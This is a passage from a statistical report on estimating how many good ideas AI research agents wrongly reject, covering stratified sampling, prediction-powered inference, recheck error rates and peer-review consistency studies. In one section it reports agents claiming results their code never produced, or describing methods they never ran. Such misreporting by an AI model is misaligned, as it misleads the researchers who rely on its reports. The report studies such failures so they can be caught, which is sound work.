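| Proportional | 31 / 269 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 37 |
| Neyman | 114 / 186 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 54 |

Dividing the pile into strata barely helps by itself, as the second row shows. The improvement comes from oversampling the narrow rejections, and a wrong guess about where the misses are worsens the estimate less than a right guess improves it. The last column shows a more serious drawback. It gives the 95% upper limit on the number of misses if no recheck succeeds, with no assumption about where the misses are. The Neyman design rechecks fewer ideas from the large stratum, so failures there rule out fewer misses.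 A team that mainly wants a best estimate should oversample, but one that mainly wants to show that few good ideas were lost may be better off drawing from the whole pile.

If the team used all 300 rechecks on the 400 narrow rejections, it could estimate the number of misses among them with a standard error of about 2, but it would learn nothing about the other 3,500 ideas. With 21 successes and 12 narrow misses, the false-negative rate is 36% if the other ideas contain no misses and 84% if they contain 100, and the rechecks would give the same results in both cases. Applying the 3% rate from the narrow rejections to the whole pile would give 117 misses, when there are actually 15 or 16. The team can estimate the overall rate only if every stratum has some chance of selection, however small.

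Rechecking only the best-looking rejects is still a sensible way to recover good ideas. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses a similar problem in safety testing, where a quick first round has missed some prompts that can make a language model misbehave. It ranks the unresolved prompts by priority for further testing, explicitly without first estimating how likely each one is to fail. A research programme can run a similar search alongside its random sample, on a separate budget.

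### What risk-guided sampling gained in trials

The halved variance in the example above comes from invented rates that differ by a factor of 30. Tang and colleagues tested the same approach on medical records and found much smaller gains.

Their problem is structured like ours. Software flags patients who probably had some outcome, and reviewers can read the charts of all the flagged patients but only a few of the many unflagged ones. The statisticians first divide the unflagged patients into strata by the software's risk score. Reviewers then read the charts of a pilot sample drawn at random from all the unflagged patients, and the statisticians use the results to estimate how common missed cases are in each stratum. If they expect Neyman's rule to give a variance at least about 9% lower than continued random sampling, they use it to allocate the remaining reviews. Otherwise, they continue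 sampling at random. The final estimate combines the pilot with the later reviews, using weights fixed in advance.

Tang and colleagues simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios, repeating each one 2,000 times. They varied how common the outcome was (5%, 10% or 20%), how accurate the software was, how strongly missed cases clustered among high-risk patients, the number of reviews (150 to 400) and the size of the pilot. Pooling the reviewed charts as if flagged and unflagged patients were equally likely to be reviewed overstated the share of cases the software caught by 13 percentage points on average. Both random and risk-guided sampling cut that bias to about half a percentage point, and their 95% intervals contained the true share about 96% of the time.

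Those two designs performed similarly. Risk-guided sampling reduced the typical error by about 4% when missed cases clustered strongly by risk, and by less when they clustered weakly. Gains were largest when clustering was strong and the outcome was relatively common. When the risk score was unrelated to missed cases, the rule sometimes switched to Neyman allocation anyway, but this did almost no harm. In a separate stress test, reviewers were slightly more likely to pick patients who really had the outcome, even within a stratum. Both designs then gave biased estimates, and their intervals contained the true value less often, so even a little human choice in the draw can do more damage than a poor allocation.

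They also tried the method on software that detects recurrences of breast cancer. Reviewers had read all 3,336 eligible charts, so Tang and colleagues knew the right answer for every patient with long enough follow-up and could repeat the sampling 500 times for each of three follow-up periods. Risk-guided sampling had a slightly smaller typical error at four years (10.8 percentage points against 11.1) and a slightly larger one at three and five years. Even an ideal allocation, based on every stratum's true rate, would have lowered the variance by only 7% to 19%.

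The pilot is the weak point for research ideas, because misses may be much rarer than a 5% outcome. If there are 15 or 16 misses among 3,900 ideas, a pilot of 100 finds none about two times in three. If it finds one, and the pile has five equal strata, the projected gain from switching is only about 5% for 300 rechecks, which is too little to trigger the rule. A small programme would have to set its rates from earlier rechecks or by judgement, and should then keep oversampling moderate.

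### Adding a model's guesses

A language model could also guess, for every idea in the pile, how likely it is to be a miss. Prediction-powered inference uses a few real results to correct such guesses. For a simple random sample, the estimate is

estimated misses = sum of all R guesses + (R/n) × sum of (result − guess) over the n rechecked ideas

where a result is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the guesses for 3,900 ideas add up to 40. A team rechecks 300 of them, whose guesses add up to 2.5, and finds one miss. The correction is 13 × (1 − 2.5) = −19.5, so the estimate is 20.5 misses. Without the guesses it would have been 13, but the sample happened to contain fewer promising ideas than the average, and the formula allows for that.

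Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because the random sample measures their error. Bad guesses can make it noisier, so a later version of the method multiplies every guess by a number λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased and that a well-chosen one never increases the variance. The best λ is near 1 when the guesses are good and near 0 when they are useless, but a team that has found only one or two misses has hardly any data for choosing it.

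This helps more when the guesses are closer to the results. In the example with two strata, a model that correctly guessed 3% for every narrow rejection and 0.1% for every other idea would reduce the standard error only from 13.6 to 13.5. Nearly all the variance comes from which ideas within a stratum are the misses, and this model gives every idea in a stratum the same guess. A model that could pick out 20 ideas of which 10 really worked would reduce the standard error to 11.2, but a programme with a model that good would want to use it to choose which ideas to pursue.

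Active inference also uses the guesses to choose which ideas to recheck. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that it is best to select each case with a probability proportional to the expected size of the model's error on it. This applies Neyman's rule to single ideas. In experiments with opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method sometimes needed less than a fifth as many checked cases as a conventional random sample. Many of the outcomes in those experiments, such as whether a voter approves of a president's message, are common, which makes them far easier to estimate than a 0.4% miss rate.

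The greatest danger for rejected ideas is that the guesses come from a model with the same blind spot as the agent. Suppose the agent rejects every idea involving some unfashionable technique. The pile contains 100 of these ideas, 10 of which would have worked, but the guessing model also rates them so low that each has only a 1-in-200 chance of a recheck. About 95% of the time, the team draws none of the ten, and its estimate leaves them all out with no sign that anything is wrong. Occasionally it draws one, which then counts as 200 misses. The estimate is still right on average, but that doesn't help a team that will run the procedure only once.

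Zrnic and Candès recognise this problem and recommend mixing the model's chances with equal chances. With an even mix and 300 rechecks, each of the ten would have about a 4% chance of selection and would count as 24 misses if found. Their contribution to the standard error falls from 45 to 15. In a simple random sample it would be 11, so here using the model makes the estimate worse even when its chances get only half the weight.

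This also happens with real data. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval from a Pew survey, using a model deliberately trained on little data. Choosing whom to ask by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing at random. The paper's remedy mixes the two methods according to an estimate of how good the uncertainty scores are, and it beat both. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same problem by learning a smoother selection rule. Both remedies need data on where the model goes wrong. A programme that has only the results of ideas it pursued would first need to recheck some rejected ideas drawn with equal chances, because its existing data come from the same selection that created the blind spot.

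Most of these methods select each case by a separate weighted coin toss, so the number of rechecks is random. A team planning for 300 could easily end up with 270 or 330, which matters if each takes days of computing. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) describes a way to get exactly the planned number, in effect by repeating the tosses until the total is right and adjusting the weights so that each case keeps its intended chance of selection. Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples this is never less precise than the ordinary method. They also found that simple random sampling can do better than both when a very bad model sets the weights.

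All these methods normally rely on confidence intervals that assume a large, informative sample. A sample with only two misses doesn't meet that assumption, for the reasons Cronin and Vickers gave. A programme with few successes would probably do best with two or three strata, moderate oversampling and exact confidence limits, using a model's guesses only to form the strata.

### One field inside the pile

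A low rate for the whole pile can hide a high rate in one field. Suppose 200 of the 3,900 rejected ideas concern AI safety and 10 of those (5%) are misses, while the other 3,700 contain 5 or 6. The false omission rate is then 0.4% overall, but more than 30 times as high in safety research as elsewhere. These figures are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured this rate for safety research by AI agents. Such a gap is plausible if an agent scores ideas by how much they should improve a benchmark, because the benefit of a safety idea is often harder to quantify.

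A random sample of 300 from the whole pile would include about 15 safety ideas, and 45% of the time it would include none of the ten misses. Finding no misses among 15 rechecked safety ideas is compatible with a wrong-rejection rate of up to 17% for safety ideas.

A model's guesses can make this worse. Mozer shows that a single correction calculated from all the checked cases gives biased comparisons between groups if the model errs more in one group than in another. Checking more cases doesn't reduce the bias. If a model guessed 0.4% for every idea in this pile, its guesses would be right on average and the correction would be close to zero. The estimate for safety research would remain about 0.4%, against a true 5%, however many ideas the team rechecked. The team has to calculate the correction for safety research from safety rechecks alone, so it needs enough of them.

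Making safety research its own stratum allows those rechecks with at most a small loss of precision for the whole pile. If the team moves 45 rechecks there, for 60 in total, its chance of finding none of the ten misses drops to about 2.5%. If the team found no misses in those 60, it could put the miss rate for safety ideas at 4% or less. The standard error for the whole pile falls from 13.6 to 10.1, because the extra rechecks go to the field with the most misses. If safety ideas were no different from the others, it would rise only to 14.6.

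Strong reassurance about a small field takes many more rechecks. To show that the rate of wrongful rejection among the 200 safety ideas is below 5%, the team needs 51 rechecks that find no wrongful rejections. To show that it is below 1%, the team needs 155, more than three-quarters of the field. About 300 such rechecks would show that the rate for the whole pile is below 1%, but if the pile consisted of ten fields with 390 ideas each, the same assurance for each field would take 205 rechecks per field, or 2,050 altogether. Few programmes could do that many, so a team should name the one or two fields in which a wrongful rejection would matter most before it sees any results. If it looks through ten fields afterwards and reports the one with the highest rate, that rate will often be high by chance.

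## How much budget does each recheck need, and what if the recheck is wrong?

The calculations so far assume that a recheck always gets the right answer. But like the agent's original attempt, a recheck can miss a good idea because its code has a bug, its experiment is too small or it runs out of time. It can also report success for an idea that doesn't work, through luck or a flawed experiment. A recheck's sensitivity is the chance that it recognises an idea that works, and its specificity is the chance that it rejects an idea that doesn't. Nearly all rejected ideas presumably don't work, so false successes can outnumber the wrongly rejected ideas even if their rate is low.

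### Why most reported successes could be false

Suppose that 0.5% of rejected ideas are misses and that rechecks have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If f is the false omission rate, the share of rechecks that report success is

reported rate = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

which comes to 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995, or about 1.3%. Real misses supply 0.35 percentage points of that and false successes supply almost a full point, so about three-quarters of the reported successes are false. A team that rechecked 300 of DeepScientist's 3,900 untested ideas would get about four reported successes, of which one would be real. If it counted all four, it would estimate 52 misses instead of 19.5, and a false-negative rate of 71% instead of 48%.

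Solving the equation for f gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

f = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A reported rate of 1.345% gives 0.00345 / 0.69, which is 0.5% again. Researchers now use the same formula for AI systems that grade other systems' work, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

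The correction works on average, but it is very noisy when there are few successes. In the example, each additional reported success raises the estimate by about 19 misses. Two successes give an estimate of minus 19, three give zero, and four give 19. The team would get two or fewer successes, and therefore a negative estimate, about 23% of the time. Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval helps little because it relies on a normal approximation and, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, performs poorly.

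The team also has to know the specificity very accurately. If the reported rate is 1.345% and the specificity is 99.5% instead of 99%, the pile contains about 47 misses. If it is 98.5%, the formula gives a negative number. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In a survey of pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate validation study had found that the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the small number of uninfected people in the validation study. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with a second it would have been −1%.

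A research programme could measure specificity by rechecking ideas it already knows don't work. But even with 300 such ideas, the uncertainty in specificity alone would give the estimated number of misses a standard error of about 32, which is more than the actual number of misses in the pile.

A specificity of 99% may also be optimistic. Only 6 of the 19 ideas that CodeScientist flagged held up. The other 13 were false alarms, out of 44 ideas that led to no discovery, which implies a specificity of about 70%. That figure is probably too low, since the system had five tries at each idea and the outside reviewers also judged whether results were new. At 70%, though, 300 rechecks would produce about 90 false successes.

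Some research agents are built in a way that makes false successes more likely. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, once the system has a working version of an idea, it modifies the code and reruns the experiment up to 50 times, and moves on as soon as one version beats the existing method. If a worthless idea had a 2% chance of winning by luck on each try, it would have a 64% chance of winning at least once in 50 independent tries. Retrying is useful in a recheck because it can also show that a good idea failed only because of bad code. But the team then has to test the winning version once more, on data that wasn't used to choose it.

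False successes can also come from a report that doesn't match the experiment. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of models and software on 100 research tasks and found agents claiming results their code did not produce, or describing methods they had never run. They also compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 of these runs. A judge that read only the transcript found 64% of the failures the experts had identified, while one that could also open the code, logs and data found 81%. Anyone who reviews a reported success should therefore have all the files, not just the write-up.

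### Replicating the successes

A team should count a reported success as a miss only after an independent recheck repeats it, using new code written from the description of the idea and, where possible, fresh data. If the two rechecks' errors are unrelated, requiring both to succeed lowers sensitivity from 70% to 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and the chance of a false success from 1% to 0.01%. About 4% of the ideas that pass both rechecks are then false successes, compared with 74% when only one recheck is required.

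Replication also adds little work, because so few ideas need it. After 300 rechecks, the team has about four successes to repeat. Some real misses will fail the second recheck, but the estimate still gets more precise. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 38 to 23, compared with 15 if every recheck were right. Having so few ideas to replicate also lets the team test each one thoroughly. If the second recheck has a sensitivity of 95%, the combined sensitivity is 67% and the standard error is about 20.

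Two rechecks of the same idea rarely fail for entirely separate reasons. As with the drug compounds, good ideas that pass once are probably easier to recognise, so more than 70% of them will pass again and the combined sensitivity will be between 49% and 70%. Shared causes of false success are worse, because they let the same bad idea pass both rechecks. Suppose half of the false successes come from a fault in the benchmark, such as test questions that leaked into the training data, and both rechecks use that benchmark. About two-thirds of the ideas that pass twice would then be false. The next section discusses using a different team, which may avoid some of these shared errors.

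### Many shallow rechecks or a few deep ones

Suppose replication has removed nearly all the false successes. The team counts a miss only if it draws the idea, with probability p, and then recognises it, with probability s, where s is the sensitivity of the whole procedure. Each counted miss therefore represents 1/(ps) misses. The variance, which was M(1 − p)/p when rechecks were always right, becomes M(1 − ps)/(ps), or roughly M/(ps) when ps is small. If each recheck costs c, a budget of B pays for B/c of them, so p is B/(cR). Substituting this gives

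variance of estimated misses ≈ (M × R / B) × (c / s)

The team can't change the number of misses (M) or the number of rejected ideas (R). For a fixed total budget, it gets the most precise estimate by using the kind of recheck with the lowest ratio of budget per recheck to sensitivity.

The table compares a shallow recheck, which uses 1 unit of budget and has a sensitivity of 0.3, with a deep recheck, which uses 4 units and has a sensitivity of 0.8. In both cases, the total budget is 1,200 units and the pile has 3,900 ideas, including 19.5 misses. The first comparison includes no budget for set-up, and the second adds 2 units per idea for set-up.

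| Recheck | Cost each | Sensitivity | Number affordable | Misses recognised, on average | Cost / sensitivity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no set-up | 1 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 14 |
| Deep, no set-up | 4 | 0.8 | 300 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 17 |
| Shallow, with set-up | 3 | 0.3 | 400 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 25 |
| Deep, with set-up | 6 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 21 |

Shallow rechecks are better when set-up uses no budget, but deep rechecks become better once set-up uses more than 0.8 units, which is less than a shallow recheck itself uses.

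Set-up includes understanding the idea, getting the existing method to run and preparing the data. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives some idea of how long this takes. It took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's own method from its code, and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to beat the existing methods within 12 hours and $10 of model use. The agent needed 99 minutes on average before its first attempt at the main test, from 14 minutes on one task to over four hours on another. The agent started with working code for the existing methods, which a rejected idea may not come with. Set-up could easily take up most of a two-hour recheck.

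### What a larger budget buys

The choice depends on how quickly sensitivity rises with budget. Nobody seems to have measured this for rejected ideas, but several recent studies gave agents more time on other research tasks.

In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write new training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours increased the strongest agent's scores on the three groups of tasks from 0.31 to 0.56, from 0.06 to 0.44 and from 0.18 to 0.62, but the cost of each usable task hardly changed. If rechecks behaved the same way, cost divided by sensitivity would be the same for both time limits, and neither would give a more precise estimate.

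Over longer periods, the gains seem to shrink. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if it does as well as the human medallists. People have won medals in all of them, so the share in which an agent wins one is a little like sensitivity. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), the number of competitions with a medal-standard result kept rising after the first four hours. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 70.7% of the competitions after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48, with one run at each budget. Doubling the time therefore added four medals and raised the average time per medal from 34 hours to 63. On those figures, a second day adds too little to justify the time unless the aim is to find the hardest ideas.

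Garikaparthi and colleagues found that progress usually stopped after about nine hours. They resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, and none improved. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries. Results varied far more between separate attempts. The agent's typical score was 39% of the published result, but the best of three attempts averaged 76%. Some of this gap is luck, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but the gap still suggests that starting over can help more than extending a run.

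Four shallow attempts at the same idea would use 4 units of budget. If their failures were independent, they would recognise a good idea 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, nearly as often as the deep recheck in the table. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Four attempts would also give four chances of a false success, which makes replication more important.

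An agent may also work differently if it knows it has more time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave one agent nearly identical instructions with different time limits. Longer limits led to better final results, but the agent's performance at the same point in the run varied significantly with the limit, probably because it explores more when it expects to have more time. A team therefore can't estimate the sensitivity of a four-hour recheck from the first four hours of a 24-hour one.

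Budget alone is a poor measure of depth, because some systems waste much of it. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes a system that scored 11 points higher than the best comparable one at reproducing published papers when both used the same model. It cost about $12 a task, while another system, IterativeAgent, cost $55. People may also use long budgets better than some agents do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts when time was short and worse when it was long. Newer agents may have closed that gap, so a programme should measure sensitivity again whenever it changes its recheck model or software.

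### When a recheck is too shallow

Even without set-up costs, shallow rechecks are worse than the table suggests, because its figures are calculated as if the team knew the sensitivity, s, of each kind of recheck. The estimate of misses is inversely proportional to s. If the team believes that a shallow recheck has a sensitivity of 0.3 when it is really 0.2, its estimate is a third too low. If it believes that a deep recheck has a sensitivity of 0.8 when it is really 0.7, its estimate is only an eighth too low. Rechecking more ideas doesn't reduce this error.

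The problem is greatest when no recheck succeeds. The earlier limit of 37 misses after 300 rechecks assumed perfect rechecks. The limit rises to about 54 with a sensitivity of 0.7, and to about 128 with a sensitivity of 0.3. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI judge that missed most of the faults in customer conversations. When such a judge reports almost no faults, its report is very weak evidence of how many there are.

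Some ideas also show no benefit until an experiment is large enough. Suppose an idea raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 53%, and a recheck compares the old and new methods on two separate sets of 100 questions. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 7 percentage points, more than twice the real improvement. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the improvement about 6% of the time, and would wrongly find an improvement in a worthless idea 2.5% of the time. To detect the real improvement 80% of the time, the recheck would need about 4,400 questions in each set.

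At 6% and 2.5%, the recheck hardly distinguishes a good idea from a worthless one. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is only 0.037, so the formula multiplies every chance fluctuation by 27. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

Other ideas have no effect at small scale, perhaps because they solve a problem that only large models have. If half of the misses in a pile are like this, giving every rejected idea a shallow recheck would find at most half of the misses. Whether these ideas count as misses depends on which meaning of "wrongly rejected" the team has chosen, so the team should record the budget at which each idea first succeeded.

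### Planting ideas that work

To measure sensitivity, a team can mix planted ideas, which already have a confirmed result, with the rejected ones. The people or agents doing the rechecks must not know which ideas are planted. If they recognise 16 of 20 planted ideas as good, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 56% to 94%. If they recognise 6, it is 30%, with an interval from 12% to 54%. Since the team divides by the sensitivity to estimate the number of misses, the top of the range for that estimate is about 1.7 times the bottom in the first case and 4.6 times in the second, before adding sampling error. This is another reason to prefer deep rechecks.

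Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a test very close to this. They first confirmed that each paper's method produced roughly the published results in their set-up, then removed the method and gave their agent a short description of it. The agent did not match the published result on any of the five tasks. On one, which involved learning new categories without forgetting old ones, it implemented the idea faithfully but scored 78.5%, against 86.8% for the existing method. On another, the idea was to train a simulated robot partly on artificial experience. The agent understood this, but its code never generated any, and it scored 71 points against a published 4,101.

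Used as a recheck, this agent would have rejected all five of five good ideas. That result is compatible with a sensitivity of up to 45%, and the agent had only $10 and a 2025 model, so it doesn't predict how current systems would perform. It does show that a recheck can wrongly reject a good idea because the agent can't carry it out.

The share of experiments that run can depend heavily on which model writes the code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed for improving a model's training in mathematics. When Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the code, 84% of the ideas ran and gave a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. On a second problem, the figures were 90% and 78%. If good ideas are as hard to code as bad ones, a recheck's sensitivity can't exceed the share of its experiments that run.

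Planted ideas are probably easier to recognise than real misses. Somebody has already found that a planted idea works, often because its effect was large and clear, while a real miss has already looked unpromising or failed a small test. The model may also have read about the planted idea in training. And people who know why an idea works tend to describe it better than an agent that dropped it after a few minutes.

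An agent's success at reproducing an idea can depend heavily on how the idea is described. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 successive improvements in the speed of training a small language model. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. Agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40 to 43% when the hint was pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but only 16 to 26% when it was a description in ordinary language. The best combination of hints and software reached 46%. A team that described its planted ideas in pseudocode and its rejected ideas in a sentence or two could therefore overestimate sensitivity by a factor of two. Zhao and colleagues also note that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, in which case they would do even worse on unfamiliar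 ideas.

If rechecks recognise 80% of planted ideas but only 50% of real misses, the team will underestimate the misses by three-eighths. The same problem affects any use of the Rogan-Gladen correction on cases other than those used to measure the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how accurately an AI judge recognised similar points in different reviews, using a sample built around AI-written reviews. It then applied those error rates to pairs of human-written reviews, and calls the assumption behind this plausible but untested.

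A team can make planted ideas more realistic by running them through the agent's ordinary selection step and planting only those that it rejects. The team should describe them in the same format and detail as the other log entries, and include some with small effects and some that work only at larger scale. Unpublished results are best, because no model can have read them. Researchers could supply these before publication, as they did with the questions for Kirgis and colleagues. Even with these precautions, the team should treat the measured sensitivity as an upper limit and show how the estimate changes if the true sensitivity is lower.

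### Rechecking in two stages

A team can also measure the sensitivity of shallow rechecks on real rejected ideas. It gives every sampled idea a shallow recheck, then deeply rechecks all the ideas that passed and a random subset of those that failed. As before, the team weights each miss it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, which here is the chance of getting a deep recheck.

Suppose the team has 1,200 units and there is no set-up cost. It gives 400 of the 3,900 ideas a shallow recheck, and about five pass. It then gives a deep recheck to those five and to 195 of the 395 that failed. Each miss found by the deep recheck counts as 9.75 if it passed the shallow recheck, because the team sampled 400 of the 3,900 ideas, and as about 20 if it failed, because only about half of the failed ideas got a deep recheck. The team adds up these counts and divides the total by the deep recheck's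 sensitivity of 0.8.

If the team saved money by giving deep rechecks only to the ideas that passed the shallow recheck, it would underestimate the false-negative rate. The shallow recheck detects only 30% of the misses, so the team would find evidence of about 6 misses instead of 19.5 and put the rate at 22% instead of 48%. It also wouldn't know how many of the ideas that failed the shallow recheck were wrongly rejected, which is the same problem it had with the original rejections.

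The two-stage design can be less precise than deep rechecks alone. In this example its standard error is about 19 misses, compared with 17 if the team had spent the whole budget on 300 deep rechecks. With these budgets per recheck, the two-stage design is more precise only if a shallow recheck can detect at least about two-thirds of the misses that a deep one can, and here it detects three-eighths.

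The deep rechecks give the team a way to check the shallow ones without relying on planted ideas. One round yields little, since 200 deep rechecks would find only about one miss in total, but the team can combine the results of several rounds. If shallow rechecks turn out to overlook very little, the team can do fewer deep ones. If most of the misses are among the ideas that failed the shallow stage, it should stop using shallow rechecks.

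The team should probably start each deep recheck from scratch instead of extending the shallow one. Extending it avoids repeating the set-up, but Garikaparthi and colleagues gained nothing by resuming old runs, and an agent that continues a failed experiment may keep the bug that made it fail.

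## Who should carry out the recheck?

A programme can return a rejected idea to the agent that dropped it and allow more time. It can also give the idea to a fresh copy of that agent without the earlier notes and code, to an agent built on a different model, or to human researchers. Each choice can expose some causes of wrongful rejection but not others.

| Who rechecks the idea | Too little budget | Early wrong turn | Blind spot of one model | Blind spot common to many models |
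|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, larger budget | Yes | Seldom | No | No |
| Fresh copy, same budget | No | Yes | No | No |
| Different model, same budget | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human team | Usually | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

An early wrong turn is a bug, a misreading or a hasty conclusion on which the agent bases its later work. A larger budget seldom fixes it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent argued that its problem had no solution, and with more time it would probably just have written a longer paper. A fresh copy of the agent isn't committed to the earlier mistake and may take a better route.

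A blind spot is a kind of idea that a model misjudges every time, so a fresh copy of the model will misjudge it too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared fresh copies with different models on the much simpler task of making rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Luck can affect a long research project more than a single estimate, so fresh copies probably help more there. But they are a poor way to find blind spots, and even a different model may share many of them.

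### Separating the team from the budget

The rechecks described so far often use both a new team and a larger budget. If such a recheck succeeds, it shows that the rejection was wrong but not what would have prevented it. To find out, the programme can test the same ideas under all four combinations of team (old or new) and budget (normal or larger).

Suppose it does this with 40 ideas that are known to work but that the agent rejected. The numbers below are invented.

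| | Normal budget | Four times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| New team | 10 of 40 (25%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Changing both the budget and the team raises recognition by 50 percentage points. The larger budget alone adds 20 points and the new team alone adds 15, so the other 15 appear only when both change. A programme that filled in only the top-left and bottom-right cells would measure the 50-point gain but couldn't tell whether to buy more computing time or use another model.

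This design doesn't work well on a random sample of rejected ideas. If 0.5% of them are misses and the programme splits 300 rechecks four ways, each group of 75 will contain about 0.4 misses on average. A better plan is to give every sampled idea to the new team with the larger budget, and then try each confirmed miss from scratch under the other three combinations of team and budget. Over several rounds, this would show how many of the confirmed misses needed a bigger budget, a new team or both. The plan couldn't explain misses that the new team also failed to recognise.

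### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often decisions differ when only the reviewing team changes. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers at random into two committees, and had both committees review each chosen paper independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

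The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

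In 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with 17.5% in 2014. The 2021 figure counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as rejected by both committees. Without those papers, it would be 18%.

When two committees disagreed about a paper, the one that accepted it may have been wrong, so these percentages are not false omission rates. If there is a right decision for every paper, one committee erred in each of the 203 disagreements, so the two made at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%. The disagreements don't give an upper limit, because both committees could have been wrong about any of the papers they agreed on. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers for having many references. They would always agree, but their decisions would have nothing to do with quality.

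Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the area chairs, who had overseen the reviews, what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the area chair said the paper was borderline. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements were easier to settle because one committee had found a flaw that anyone could check, either an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work, and the other had overlooked it.

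Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. The two were essentially uncorrelated among the accepted papers. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, the result is no reason to assume that a second committee that scored papers the same way would find the best rejected ones.

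They argue that inconsistent mistakes by reviewers may be preferable to consistent ones, which shut out the same type of paper every time. The same is true of research agents. An agent that drops a good idea through bad luck may pursue it the next time it comes up, whereas an agent with a blind spot will drop it again.

According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the 2014 and 2021 experiments are still the only direct measurements. Huang used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. These figures are probably somewhat low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement for committees of four, but the actual figure was 26.6%. One likely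 reason is that reviewers see one another's comments before settling on final scores, and the simulation treats the resulting agreement as evidence about the paper.

*APRES* (2026) ran a similar comparison with language models as the reviewers. The models disagreed less often than human committees, particularly when they came from the same family, such as two versions of Gemini. That could mean models judge papers better than people do, or that they make the same mistakes as each other.

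### How often models make the same mistakes

On questions with known answers, researchers can separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

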